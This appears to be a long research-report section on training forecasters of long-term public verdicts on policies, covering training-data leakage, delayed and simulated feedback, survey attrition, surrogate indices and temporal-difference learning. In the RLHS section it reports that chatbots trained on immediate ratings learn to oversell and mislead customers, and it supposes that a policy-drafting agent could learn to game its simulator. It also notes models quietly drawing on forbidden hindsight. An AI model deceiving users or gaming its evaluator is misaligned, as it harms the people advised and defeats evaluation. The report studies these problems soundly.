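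Researchers who use language models to predict opinion already have this problem. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) used a 2022 American survey to test a model whose training data ran to October 2023, and could not rule out that the data included summaries of the results. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) used votes in Germany's 2017 federal election, whose results are widely available online. Before any extra training, its models made errors large enough to suggest that they were not simply repeating a memorized result, but memory may still have helped indirectly.

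Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 forecasting questions, some about events the models could have read about and some about later events. The models did much better on the older questions. An instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023 removed just 48 per cent of that advantage. It removed 91 per cent for questions on business but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so many people write about elections that the outcomes are hard to suppress. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on famous referendums. An obscure poll about parking in a small town might be safer, although Li and colleagues did not test that.

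Memory explains the gap better than the possibility that the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024, which only one of the models could have read about. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, on which 0 is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The model that could have read the answers scored 0.136 and the other scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, they scored about the same, 0.23 and 0.21.

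Developers can't find the spoiled examples by reading the model's reasoning either. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8 per cent of explanations didn't refer to later events, slightly more than for the other models. Yet these models gained more from knowing about those events, which they were supposed to ignore.

A model may be able to use hindsight even if it has never seen the poll. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 per cent in that quarter. Six of the seven modern models did better than a comparison model that could not have learned the answers in training. Similarly, a model asked to predict 2021 approval as a 2019 forecaster can draw on training data about the pandemic, even if nobody ever published the poll. It is less clear how much this kind of memory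 improves a forecast. Arunkumar and colleagues found no reliable gain from memory when they used the models to help estimate economic growth, but with their data they could only have detected an improvement of roughly 9 to 13 per cent or more.

The cleanest remedy is a model whose training text contains nothing about the later events. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of chat models, each trained only on text written before a fixed date, with one version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024. The version that stops at 31 December 2005 fits the Stockholm case almost perfectly, because the trial began the following month. But these models have only about 1.55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is tiny by current standards. A forecaster built on one might fail because it learned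 too little about cities and taxes, and that failure would be weak evidence about what a stronger model could learn from the same polls.

Developers could instead use a strong recent model and keep only polls published after its training ended. They would need to leave a margin, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that a model's knowledge can extend up to a few months past its stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit. Web searches can also give the model later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters on about 390 forecasting questions each and found that both often returned information from after the chosen date. To show a model the news as it stood on the day a council adopted a charge, developers would need copies of pages saved at the time.

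New polls about old policies would shorten the wait. In 2027, the research group could ask people about 200 policies that governments adopted in 2017 and have ten-year verdicts within weeks. No model that already existed could have memorised the results, but its training data would still cover other events after 2017, so the group would need to use a model whose training data ended in 2016. The group would also have to reconstruct what people knew in 2017 from documents, and look for policies that had since been repealed.

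### Asking people again

Most feedback used to train AI systems comes from a single sitting. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that such feedback is cheap to collect but favours answers that feel supportive in the moment and sometimes lead to worse outcomes for the user. Researchers have to ask people again later to find out how often they would change their minds.

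*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension that collects both immediate and delayed ratings of chatbot conversations. When a conversation concerns something the user might act on, such as travel or a job application, BITE prompts them to rate it immediately. It then checks their Gmail for a message, such as a booking confirmation, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When one arrives, BITE shows the user the original conversation and prompts them to say whether they would now rate it differently.

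Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and users rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. They changed their ratings of trust 40 times, 32 of them downwards, and their ratings of relevance 54 times, 36 of them downwards. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downwards, and all 15 changes in harmfulness ratings were towards greater harm.

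This is weak evidence for a general rule. Trust was the only one of five qualities whose average change was statistically significant, at p = 0.045, and five independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about a fifth of the time. More than two thirds of the conversations were also about homework. The interviews are more useful because they show why people's verdicts changed. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to confidently email colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots agree with people. Following up can therefore change the verdict, which is a risk for any panel asked about the same driving charge year after year.

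BITE's trigger is a poor model for policy polls. Waiting for a relevant event gives people something to judge, but it also selects who gets asked. A pollster who rang residents just after they were fined for not paying the charge would hear from an unrepresentative group. Polling on dates fixed in advance avoids this, but some of the people asked won't have thought about the charge for years.

Developers could look for regret in ordinary chat records instead of running surveys. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found some among people who had sent AI-drafted messages and later felt that the words weren't their own. But most users who had acted on false beliefs that the AI had endorsed kept believing them. The method also misses anyone who regrets a decision but doesn't return to the same conversation to say so.

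A much larger trial shows why a later verdict needs a comparison group. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Those who followed it rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who did not.

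That result alone doesn't show that the advice was good, because people in the hobby group who had followed a suggestion gave it the same one-point bonus. The advice group had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, and the difference was gone by the follow-up. A label collected on the first day would have recorded a small harm, and a later label without the control group would have recorded a benefit. For the driving charge, the equivalent control would be a similar city without one, where pollsters ask residents about life there on the same dates. If satisfaction rises equally in both cities, the charge probably didn't cause it.

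Verdicts can also change steadily with repeated experience. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a chatbot's internal activity so that it acted warmer and tried harder to befriend people, or acted colder and more formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging, at about the same rate. The month of conversations did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

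Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate people's long-term approval of this behaviour. The friendlier versions were still ahead after a month, so first-session ratings gave the right order but exaggerated the gap. Ratings of helpfulness barely changed, so early ones would have predicted later ones well. Sadness at the end of conversations increased over the month, even as people found the friendlier versions less engaging. A forecaster trained on whether people like an AI would therefore learn a different trend from one trained on whether they would miss it.

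### People who don't come back

These studies lasted for days or weeks. Over a year, it becomes hard to keep in touch with participants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. When they tried to survey the same people again about twelve months later, only 439 took part.

| Study | Time to final survey | People at the start | Share who completed it |
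|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2 to 3 weeks | 2,302 | about 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues, daily conversations | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% |
| Kirk and colleagues, one conversation | 1 month | 1,506 | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | about 12 months | 1,182 | 37% |

Most of the loss in the last row came from people the researchers could no longer reach. Zhang and colleagues had recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and 59.5 per cent of the original participants were no longer active there. That accounts for about 704 of the 743 people who went missing. Of the 478 or so whom the researchers could still reach, about 92 per cent answered. A group planning a ten-year panel could probably do much better by asking each person at the start for several ways to contact them, but it would still lose many of them. A panel that keeps 90 per cent of its members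 each year, which would be very good, has only 35 per cent left after ten years.

The bigger danger is that the people who stay differ from those who leave. In the Character.AI study, heavier users and people who started with higher well-being were less likely to return. So comparing the average well-being of the original 1,182 people with that of the 439 who returned would probably show a decline even if nobody's well-being had changed.

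Uneven dropout could also produce a false trend in approval. Suppose 500 of a panel's 1,000 members approve of the driving charge, 500 don't, and nobody changes their mind. After ten years, 45 per cent of the supporters still answer, but only 30 per cent of the opponents do, because some of them moved away to avoid the charge. The panel now has 225 supporters and 150 opponents, so approval appears to have risen from 50 to 60 per cent. A forecaster trained on panels like this would learn to predict that people come to like driving charges over time.

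Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for the loss with a method developed by the economist James Heckman. They first used each person's answers at the start to estimate how likely that person was to return. They then added a term based on that estimate to their main equations, to account for the effect of who returned on the results. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect what the study measures. The number of tasks someone had previously completed on Prolific is a plausible candidate, since it strongly predicted who came back. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from causes that nobody measured. For example, if opponents leave the city because of the charge, and their answers at the start gave no sign that they might, the false trend remains.

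Their study also ran into two problems that a long policy panel should expect. Between the two surveys, they improved a question about why people used the chatbots, so the answers weren't fully comparable. They also couldn't tell whether Character.AI had altered its chatbots during the year. A policy can change between surveys too. Respondents in Gothenburg in 2016, for example, were judging a higher charge than the one the city had introduced.

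### Simulated hindsight

If real outcomes take too long to arrive, developers can show evaluators imagined ones. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their version reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They tested it on chatbots that advise people on what to buy, where to eat or which course to take.

Usually, people rate such advice when the conversation ends. They don't yet know whether it was good, so they give foresight feedback, a judgment that rests on what they expect to happen. Hindsight feedback comes after they have seen a real or simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues define a value for each:

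foresight value = expected benefit to the person, given what the person believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected benefit to the person, given what a separate simulator predicts

Under both definitions, the conversation can affect what the person does next. The difference is that the chatbot can also raise the foresight value by changing what the person believes.

Take a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. Count a suitable purchase at the lowest available price as 1, an unsuitable one as −1 and no purchase as 0. The chatbot recommends a set that has only a 10 per cent chance of being 8K but persuades the customer that the chance is 90 per cent. The customer buys it and expects a benefit of

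0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

so the chatbot gets a good rating. An honest chatbot would have led the customer to buy nothing, for a benefit of 0. With foresight feedback, lying pays. The simulator, which never sees the conversation, still gives the set a 10 per cent chance of being 8K. The expected benefit is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

and honesty pays. This works even if the simulator is somewhat inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change the simulator's errors in the chatbot's favour. (MONA, a method for training agents, makes the opposite choice and relies on foresight feedback, so that an agent gains nothing by tampering with later outcomes.)

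Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback gets closer to the person's full long-term interest as the simulated period grows. If each year is worth between 0 and 1 to a resident and each counts 10 per cent less than the year before, all future years together are worth at most 10. Judging after one year leaves out later effects worth up to 8.1, compared with up to 3.1 after ten years. The proof assumes that evaluators see accurate outcomes and that their preferences never change, and both assumptions are doubtful for a driving charge judged over a decade.

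A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, gave all the feedback during training in place of human evaluators. It also simulated the outcomes, producing 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice. In one of the shopping experiments, training on immediate feedback raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true benefit to customers fell to −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight led to lower satisfaction, 0.41, but a higher benefit, 0.18.

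Then Liang and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. In each of ten shopping scenarios, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback advised ten people, and one trained on simulated hindsight advised another ten. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features they couldn't see. They asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used to measure regret.

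| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so collecting more of those early ratings would hardly have helped to tell the chatbots apart. After they learned it, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell by more than a point, while the other's stayed the same. The differences in the second rating, utility and regret were all far too large to be due to chance. The outcomes in this test were the products' actual listed features, so the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes did better when people saw real ones.

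That is good evidence that showing people consequences reduces the reward for overselling, but much weaker evidence that simulation can supply ten-year verdicts. The outcomes arrived within minutes, the purchases were pretend, and each product either met the requirement or did not. Nobody had time to get used to the television or forget the old one. Liang and colleagues say that longer, many-stage processes will need more adaptable simulations.

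Keeping the agent separate from the simulator is also harder for policies. A shopping simulator doesn't need the chatbot's sales talk because the products exist independently of it. If an agent drafts the plan for a driving charge, the simulator needs the plan as input, and the agent may learn to write plans that make the simulator's predictions too optimistic. Having someone else write a neutral summary would help, but the agent could still learn to favour the kinds of policy that the simulator routinely overrates, without misleading anybody.

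The results also depend on the quality of the simulator, though perhaps less than expected. When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model, the benefit to customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. A weak simulator can apparently determine whether a television has the feature a customer asked for. Predicting how a city's residents will feel about a tax in 2037 is a different kind of task, with no list of features to check the answer against.

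*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) raises a further doubt. It studied AI agents in a simulated household and found that much of the benefit they got from imagining the results of their actions came from restating what they already knew. Notes about earlier events provided part of the same benefit with less compute. The agents' simulations were also sometimes too optimistic, which led them to attempt impossible actions.

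If this carries over to policies, a simulated verdict from 2037 only reflects the model's assumptions in 2027. A simulator in 2005 could have described Stockholm's lighter traffic quite well, because planners had forecast it. To get the later polls right, it would also have had to predict that the centre-right parties would adopt the charge and spend the money on a road. Simulation may still help evaluators think about consequences they would otherwise overlook. Researchers could measure this by giving some evaluators a simulated outcome and others a plain list of facts known on the day of adoption. The simulation has added nothing if both groups reach the same verdict.

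The research group could also simulate one-year outcomes and compare the resulting verdicts with the real polls a year later. A simulator that fails this check shouldn't be used to produce ten-year labels, and one that passes might still be wrong about year ten. Every label needs a permanent record of whether it came from residents or from a simulation, because simulated verdicts are so easy to produce that they could far outnumber the real ones. A forecaster trained on 800 real ten-year verdicts and 100,000 simulated ones would mostly learn to predict the simulator's verdicts.

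## Training a forecaster on few and late verdicts

A forecaster trained on 2,600 one-year verdicts and only 800 ten-year verdicts gets far more practice at the shorter delay. Economists, advertisers and machine-learning researchers have faced versions of this problem, and some of their methods are well suited to verdicts that arrive at set intervals. All of these methods need a way to score forecasts that doesn't reward exaggeration.

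### Scoring each forecast

When a city adopts the driving charge, the forecaster might predict a 0.2 chance that most residents will approve of it after one month, 0.45 after one year and 0.5 after ten years. Developers score each probability when the poll for that date comes in, then adjust the forecaster to improve its scores.

Suppose the true chance of majority approval is 0.7, and developers penalise the forecaster by the absolute difference between its probability and the result (1 if most residents approve, 0 if they don't). A forecast of 0.7 then receives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 receives only 0.3. Training on this penalty would push the model towards forecasting 1 whenever the true chance of approval was above 0.5.

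Squaring the distance, as the Brier score does, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Lower scores are better. If p = 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.25 and a forecast of 1 scores 0.30. This scoring rule is proper, meaning that no forecast does better on average than the true probability. The p(1 − p) part comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster would average 0.21 on questions like this one.

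Majority approval is a crude target, because 51 and 80 per cent count as the same result. Developers can instead ask for the chance that approval will exceed each multiple of 10 per cent from 10 to 90, score each answer with the Brier rule and take the average. This helps in the earlier example, where a charge will probably end at 70 per cent approval but may end at 10, so the expected share never occurs. With nine thresholds, the model's best answer is a 0.9 chance of exceeding each threshold from 20 to 60 per cent, which correctly describes the two possible outcomes.

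To train on the whole schedule, developers add up the scores for every verdict that has arrived:

total loss = sum of w(d) × (forecast for date d − result on date d)²

The weight w(d) sets how much each date counts in training. If all verdicts count equally, the one-year verdicts will dominate, because there are more than three times as many of them as ten-year verdicts. Giving the 800 ten-year verdicts more weight makes the model fit them more closely, including whatever was peculiar to the few years in which they arrived. It doesn't reward dishonest forecasts, because the scoring rule is proper at every date.

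### Fast and slow judgments

When labels are hard to collect, a model can be trained on a few of them together with many that are easier to collect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, using judgments that people make slowly, after research or careful thought. They hoped a model could learn when a person's quick guess was a good guide to the person's later answer, and so need few slow answers.

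Evans and colleagues collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks they designed. In Fermi Comparisons, people estimated the probability that one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether the driving distance between London and Amsterdam was less than 371 miles, without looking anything up. In Politifact Truth, people gave the probability that a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. Everyone answered each question three times. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to reach a slow answer. On Politifact questions, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

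The models had to predict each person's slow answer, whether or not it was correct. To imitate a shortage of slow answers, the researchers hid most of them during training. In the harshest version, only about 3 per cent of the cases (one person answering one question) kept their slow answer. On Politifact, one of the best models had a mean squared error of 0.123 with all the slow answers and 0.127 with almost none. Always predicting 50 per cent gave an error of 0.137. On Fermi, the same model's error rose from 0.098 to 0.114, compared with 0.138 for always predicting 50 per cent.

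Losing nearly all the slow answers therefore did little damage, but that may not hold for ten-year verdicts. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground. The fast and slow answers were so similar that a model could do fairly well by copying the fast ones. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds of participants were all equally accurate. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the models could not learn from the wording which questions people would find hard.

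That last problem is serious for a policy forecaster. The model with the errors above pooled other people's answers to the same question and did not use the question's content. On the day a council adopts a charge, there are no answers to pool. This part of the experiment is the most worth repeating, because modern language models are far better at processing the text of a proposal than the 2018 models were.

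The researchers also built a model that had access to the correct answers and assumed that everyone would give them with full confidence. Its error on Politifact was 0.242, much worse than always predicting 50 per cent. Another model with the correct answers instead predicted people's typical confidence for true and false statements, and its error was 0.112. Similarly, knowing what a charge will do to traffic is useful only if the forecaster also knows how residents will perceive it.

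*Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans's slides on the project's pilot study, reported a larger gap between fast and slow answers. People got 59 per cent of Fermi questions right at their quickest and 79 per cent at their slowest, while on Politifact questions they went from 56 to 65 per cent. Evans also warned that a system optimised for easily obtained signals may do well at first by the standard of slow judgment, but will eventually diverge from it.

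For policies, a slow judgment is only partly like a late one. Someone who thinks about a charge for six minutes instead of thirty seconds has the same facts to work with, while a resident in year ten has different facts and may not be the same person who lived there in year one. Developers could pay a citizens' panel to deliberate over a weekend, and the panel's verdict might well be closer to the ten-year one than a phone poll would be, but they would still need real ten-year verdicts to find out.

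### The surrogate index

Economists have a method for outcomes that arrive late. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a school system that wants to know whether smaller classes raise pupils' earnings as adults but has only their test scores so far. The school system also has older records that contain test scores and adult earnings, but not class sizes. The method uses the older records to estimate how early measurements predict the late outcome, then applies that relationship to the new policy.

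In symbols, let S stand for the early measurements, X for background facts that the policy can't have changed, and Y for the late outcome. The surrogate index is the expected late outcome in the old data:

index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x, old data]

and the estimated long-term effect is

average index with the new policy − average index without it

after adjusting for any differences in X.

Suppose some cities adopt a plain driving charge, and others, chosen at random, adopt the same charge but spend the revenue on buses. Old data on other charges give this rule for approval after ten years, in percentage points:

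20 + 0.5 × (approval at one year) + 0.3 × (share who say travel has become easier)

After one year, 40 per cent of residents approve of the plain charge and 20 per cent say travel has become easier. With the buses, 46 per cent approve and 30 per cent say travel has become easier. The index is 20 + 20 + 6 = 46 for the plain charge and 20 + 23 + 9 = 52 for the charge with buses. The estimated effect of the buses is therefore 6 points of approval in year ten, and this estimate is available nine years before it can be checked.

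The answer is right only if three assumptions hold. One is that the cities with buses did not already differ from the others in ways that affect approval but are missing from the background facts. Economists call this assumption unconfoundedness, and random assignment satisfies it.

The next assumption, surrogacy, is much harder to defend. It requires that once we know a city's one-year approval, its travel answers and its background, knowing whether it bought buses doesn't help us predict approval in year ten. This fails if the buses help in a way the survey didn't cover, such as making people in the city's poorer districts feel that the charge is fair. It also fails because the charge continues after the one-year poll. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a workshop of 26 experts on online experiments, lists this among the open problems,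 because a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, which violates the classical assumption.

Surrogacy can also fail because of hidden causes. Residents who trust their council may approve of a charge both at one year and at ten. In the old data, early approval then looks like a cause of late approval, even if trust produces both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation* (2024) explains that such confounding makes the index overestimate long-term effects and can make a harmful change look beneficial.

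The remaining assumption, comparability, is that early and late measurements are related in the same way in the old data and the new. The World Bank blog Development Impact gives the example of a job-training scheme in Guatemala, where a researcher might have to use Mexican social security records to learn how early employment predicts later employment. For a forecaster of approval, the old data differ from the new in time as well as place.

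Athey and colleagues give an example of a surrogate improving while the outcome does not. In past data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based on clicks wrongly predicts more sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error. A council could cause the same kind of error by paying drivers a rebate just before the one-year poll. If the rebate raised approval by 8 points for a month, the rule above would predict 4 extra points in year ten, though the true effect might be zero.

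### How well surrogates have worked

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. Researchers had assigned people at random in the 1980s and followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and tried to estimate that figure from its early ones, using data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early employment relates to later employment.

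| Early data used | Effect so far, in points | Surrogate index's estimate of the nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The effect faded after 18 months, so anyone who assumed it would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by almost double. The index's estimate was very close, but with only three months of data it missed most of the effect.

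It is less clear how far the economists could have trusted this result in advance, because the data a researcher would normally have cannot test the assumptions. When they restored the hidden outcomes, they found no clear sign that surrogacy had failed at 18 months, but they found that comparability had failed. The estimate was close anyway. Without the surrogacy assumption, the early data alone could establish only that the effect was between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

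Results from a wider range of programmes are less encouraging. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated the exercise on nine randomised trials in poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes 5 to 20 years later. They tried five ways of building the index, each with and without background facts. All ten versions underestimated the long-term effect on average, by 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. The average true effect was only 0.105, so the index missed about half of it or more. They think missing surrogates are a large part of the reason, because the index can't capture effects that don't pass through a measured surrogate.

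Bernard and colleagues also found no sign that the bias was smaller where the index predicted the late outcome more accurately in the old data. A forecaster can therefore score very well on past policies and still misjudge the effect of a particular change. In Stockholm, for example, an index built on residents' beliefs about traffic would have missed most of the rise in support.

Technology companies have tested surrogates over shorter periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 Netflix experiments to test whether a surrogate index based on 14 days of data would lead to the same conclusions as 63 days of data. The conclusions matched in about 95 per cent of comparisons, partly because 79 per cent of the 63-day results showed no statistically significant effect, and a method that never found an effect would have matched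 all of those. The index identified 65 per cent of the changes that the 63-day data favoured launching. The 63-day data supported 79 per cent of the launches it recommended, and none of them turned out to be significantly harmful.

The Netflix and Riverside tests were also easier than forecasting a verdict, because the outcome in each was an average over the whole period, including the early data used to predict it. The early data covered 14 of the 63 days at Netflix and 18 months of the nine years in Riverside. A ten-year poll, by contrast, includes no data from year one.

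According to Sigerson and colleagues, practitioners at 15 online platforms think that effects seldom change direction between the short and the long run, and that a measure's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. A forecaster should therefore have to outperform the guess that approval in year ten will equal approval in year one. But Sigerson and colleagues also describe reversals. Facebook removed the parts of its ranking formula that demoted clickbait and low-quality advertising pages for a random group of users. Those users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

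The workshop's other warnings apply almost unchanged to policies. An index learned from one type of experiment can mislead when applied to another, so a rule learned from road charges may be useless for school reforms. An index also goes out of date. Once people know which early measure counts, they find ways to influence it. One participant gave the example of a company that had found a link between users' activity on day 7 and day 60, and might then send them a notification every seven days.

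The participants preferred to learn surrogates from long experiments rather than from ordinary records. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21-month trial on almost 35 million listeners at the music service Pandora. In that trial, statistical methods without random assignment often got the long-term effect of advertising wrong, sometimes even its direction. Few platforms have enough long experiments to learn a good index from them alone, and governments have even fewer experiments because they seldom assign policies at random.

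A year after a charge starts, developers can use an index to update its ten-year forecast. They can also use the index to produce provisional ten-year labels for policies whose real verdicts are years away, and train the launch-day forecast on those labels. Developers should give provisional labels a low weight and mark them clearly in the records, because the forecaster will learn any bias in the index.

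### Learning from revised forecasts

A schedule of repeated verdicts allows another training method. Richard Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) describes how a model can learn from the difference between one forecast and the next instead of waiting for the outcome. Suppose a weather forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50 per cent chance of rain on Saturday, then raises it to 75 per cent on Tuesday. The increase is already a reason to think that 50 was too low for days like Monday, whatever happens on Saturday.

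Now take a driving charge for which the launch forecast gives a 0.50 chance of majority approval in year ten. After the one-year verdict, the model raises that chance to 0.62. Temporal-difference learning moves the launch forecast part of the way towards the revised one:

0.50 + 0.1 × (0.62 − 0.50) = 0.512

The 0.1 is the step size, which sets how much the model learns from each case. The update comes nine years before the ten-year verdict and changes the launch forecast that the model will give for the next similar charge. The forecast already on record for this charge stays the same.

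Ordinary training would wait until year ten, then move the launch forecast to 0.55 if most residents approved or 0.45 if they didn't. Either step is about four times as large as the step toward the revised forecast of 0.62, and much of its size is due to luck. The revised forecast already averages over what might still happen, so it is a steadier target, provided it is accurate. Sutton proved that the method reaches the right answer in some special cases, and argued that on most real prediction problems it is more accurate than conventional training and needs less memory.

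When the ten-year verdict arrives, training can use it to correct both the one-year forecast and the launch forecast. Suppose most residents approve. The one-year forecast was 0.38 too low, so it moves up by 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. A setting called λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, determines how much of this correction also reaches the launch forecast. At λ = 0 none of it does, and the launch forecast is adjusted only toward the one-year forecast. At λ = 0.5 the launch forecast moves up by another 0.019. At λ = 1 it moves up by the full 0.038, and its two steps add up to 0.012 + 0.038 = 0.05, the same as ordinary training would have given.

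A high λ makes training slower but safer. With λ = 0, the launch forecast is only as good as the one-year forecast it is trained to match, and that forecast must account for everything from launch day that still matters, such as a clause that doubles the charge in year six. This requirement is close to the surrogacy assumption. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (2023) makes the connection directly, using ideas from reinforcement learning to estimate effects that continue after an experiment ends.

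The method fails completely if no real ten-year verdict ever enters the chain. Suppose only 30 per cent of charges like this one would have majority approval in year ten, but the model's one-year forecasts for year ten stay at 0.62. Each new case moves the launch forecast closer to 0.62: 0.512, then 0.523, then 0.533. Eventually the two forecasts agree, the differences vanish and the training error falls to zero. Yet the expected Brier score is

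0.3 × 0.7 + (0.62 − 0.3)² = 0.31

which is worse than the 0.25 that the model would get by always saying 0.50. Any other number would have satisfied the training just as well. More one-year verdicts can't fix this, because they show how people feel at one year, and the model has to guess what that implies for year ten.

Actual ten-year verdicts on some policies are enough to start correcting the chain. The model learns how opinion changes between year one and year ten from the 800 policies with both verdicts, which improves its forecasts for newer policies when they are revised at year one. But this again assumes that opinion of later policies will follow the same path as opinion of the earlier ones.

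The revisions are useful for finding errors as well as for training. If launch forecasts take account of all the evidence available at the time, nobody should be able to predict which way the revisions will go. An individual forecast may rise or fall a lot, but the average change should be about zero. Suppose the launch forecasts for 200 policies average 0.50, and a year later the forecasts for the same ten-year verdicts average 0.58. Either the launch forecasts were too low or the new ones are too high. Developers can also look for patterns within the group. If forecasts usually rise for charges that pay for buses and fall for other charges, the launch forecasts probably underestimate how much the buses increase approval.

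Developers can run this check years before the ten-year verdicts arrive, but a boom or a recession can move 200 forecasts in the same direction even when the model isn't at fault, so they need to look at the drift over several years. A model that always gives every policy a forecast of 0.50 would also pass the check.

### Verdicts that are not yet due

By the end of 2040, the research group will have one-year verdicts on 2,600 policies but ten-year verdicts on only 800 of them. Suppose 480 of the 800 ten-year polls, or 60 per cent, show majority approval. If a programmer stores each of the 1,800 missing verdicts as a zero, the database will show 480 approvals among 2,600 policies, or 18 per cent. A forecaster trained on it would learn that people usually disapprove of a policy after ten years, and would predict the lowest approval for recent kinds of policy, since those have the most missing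 verdicts.

Statisticians call such results censored because observation stopped too early to record them. When poll dates are fixed, developers can simply leave the missing results out of the loss and train on the ones they have.

Some useful targets have no fixed date, such as whether approval will ever reach 50 per cent. Online advertisers have the same difficulty with purchases, which can follow an advertisement by up to a month. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, added a second model that estimates the delay, to help decide whether someone who hasn't bought anything yet should count as a no. If p is the chance that the event will ever happen, and delays follow an exponential curve with an average of m, then

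chance that it hasn't happened by time t = (1 − p) + p × e^(−t/m)

Suppose 60 per cent of driving charges eventually win a majority, taking three years on average. A charge that still lacks a majority after one year has about a 52 per cent chance of eventually winning one, but after six years the chance falls to 17 per cent. It would therefore be a mistake to count the charge as a failure after one year, but a fair guess after six.

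Some policies are repealed before people can be polled about them. Leaving these policies out makes approval look too high, so the forecaster should give a separate probability that a policy will survive until each poll.

### Retraining

The research group gets new verdicts every year, so its developers can keep retraining the forecaster. This is the main way to keep the relationship it has learned from going out of date. If residents become less patient with new charges in the 2030s, one-year verdicts will show it long before ten-year ones do. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the trade-off in advertising, where companies can wait for accurate labels or train on fresh data before all the purchases are recorded. Developers of a policy forecaster can hardly choose to wait, because they would have to put off training for ten years,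 whereas an advertiser is only inconvenienced by a month's delay.

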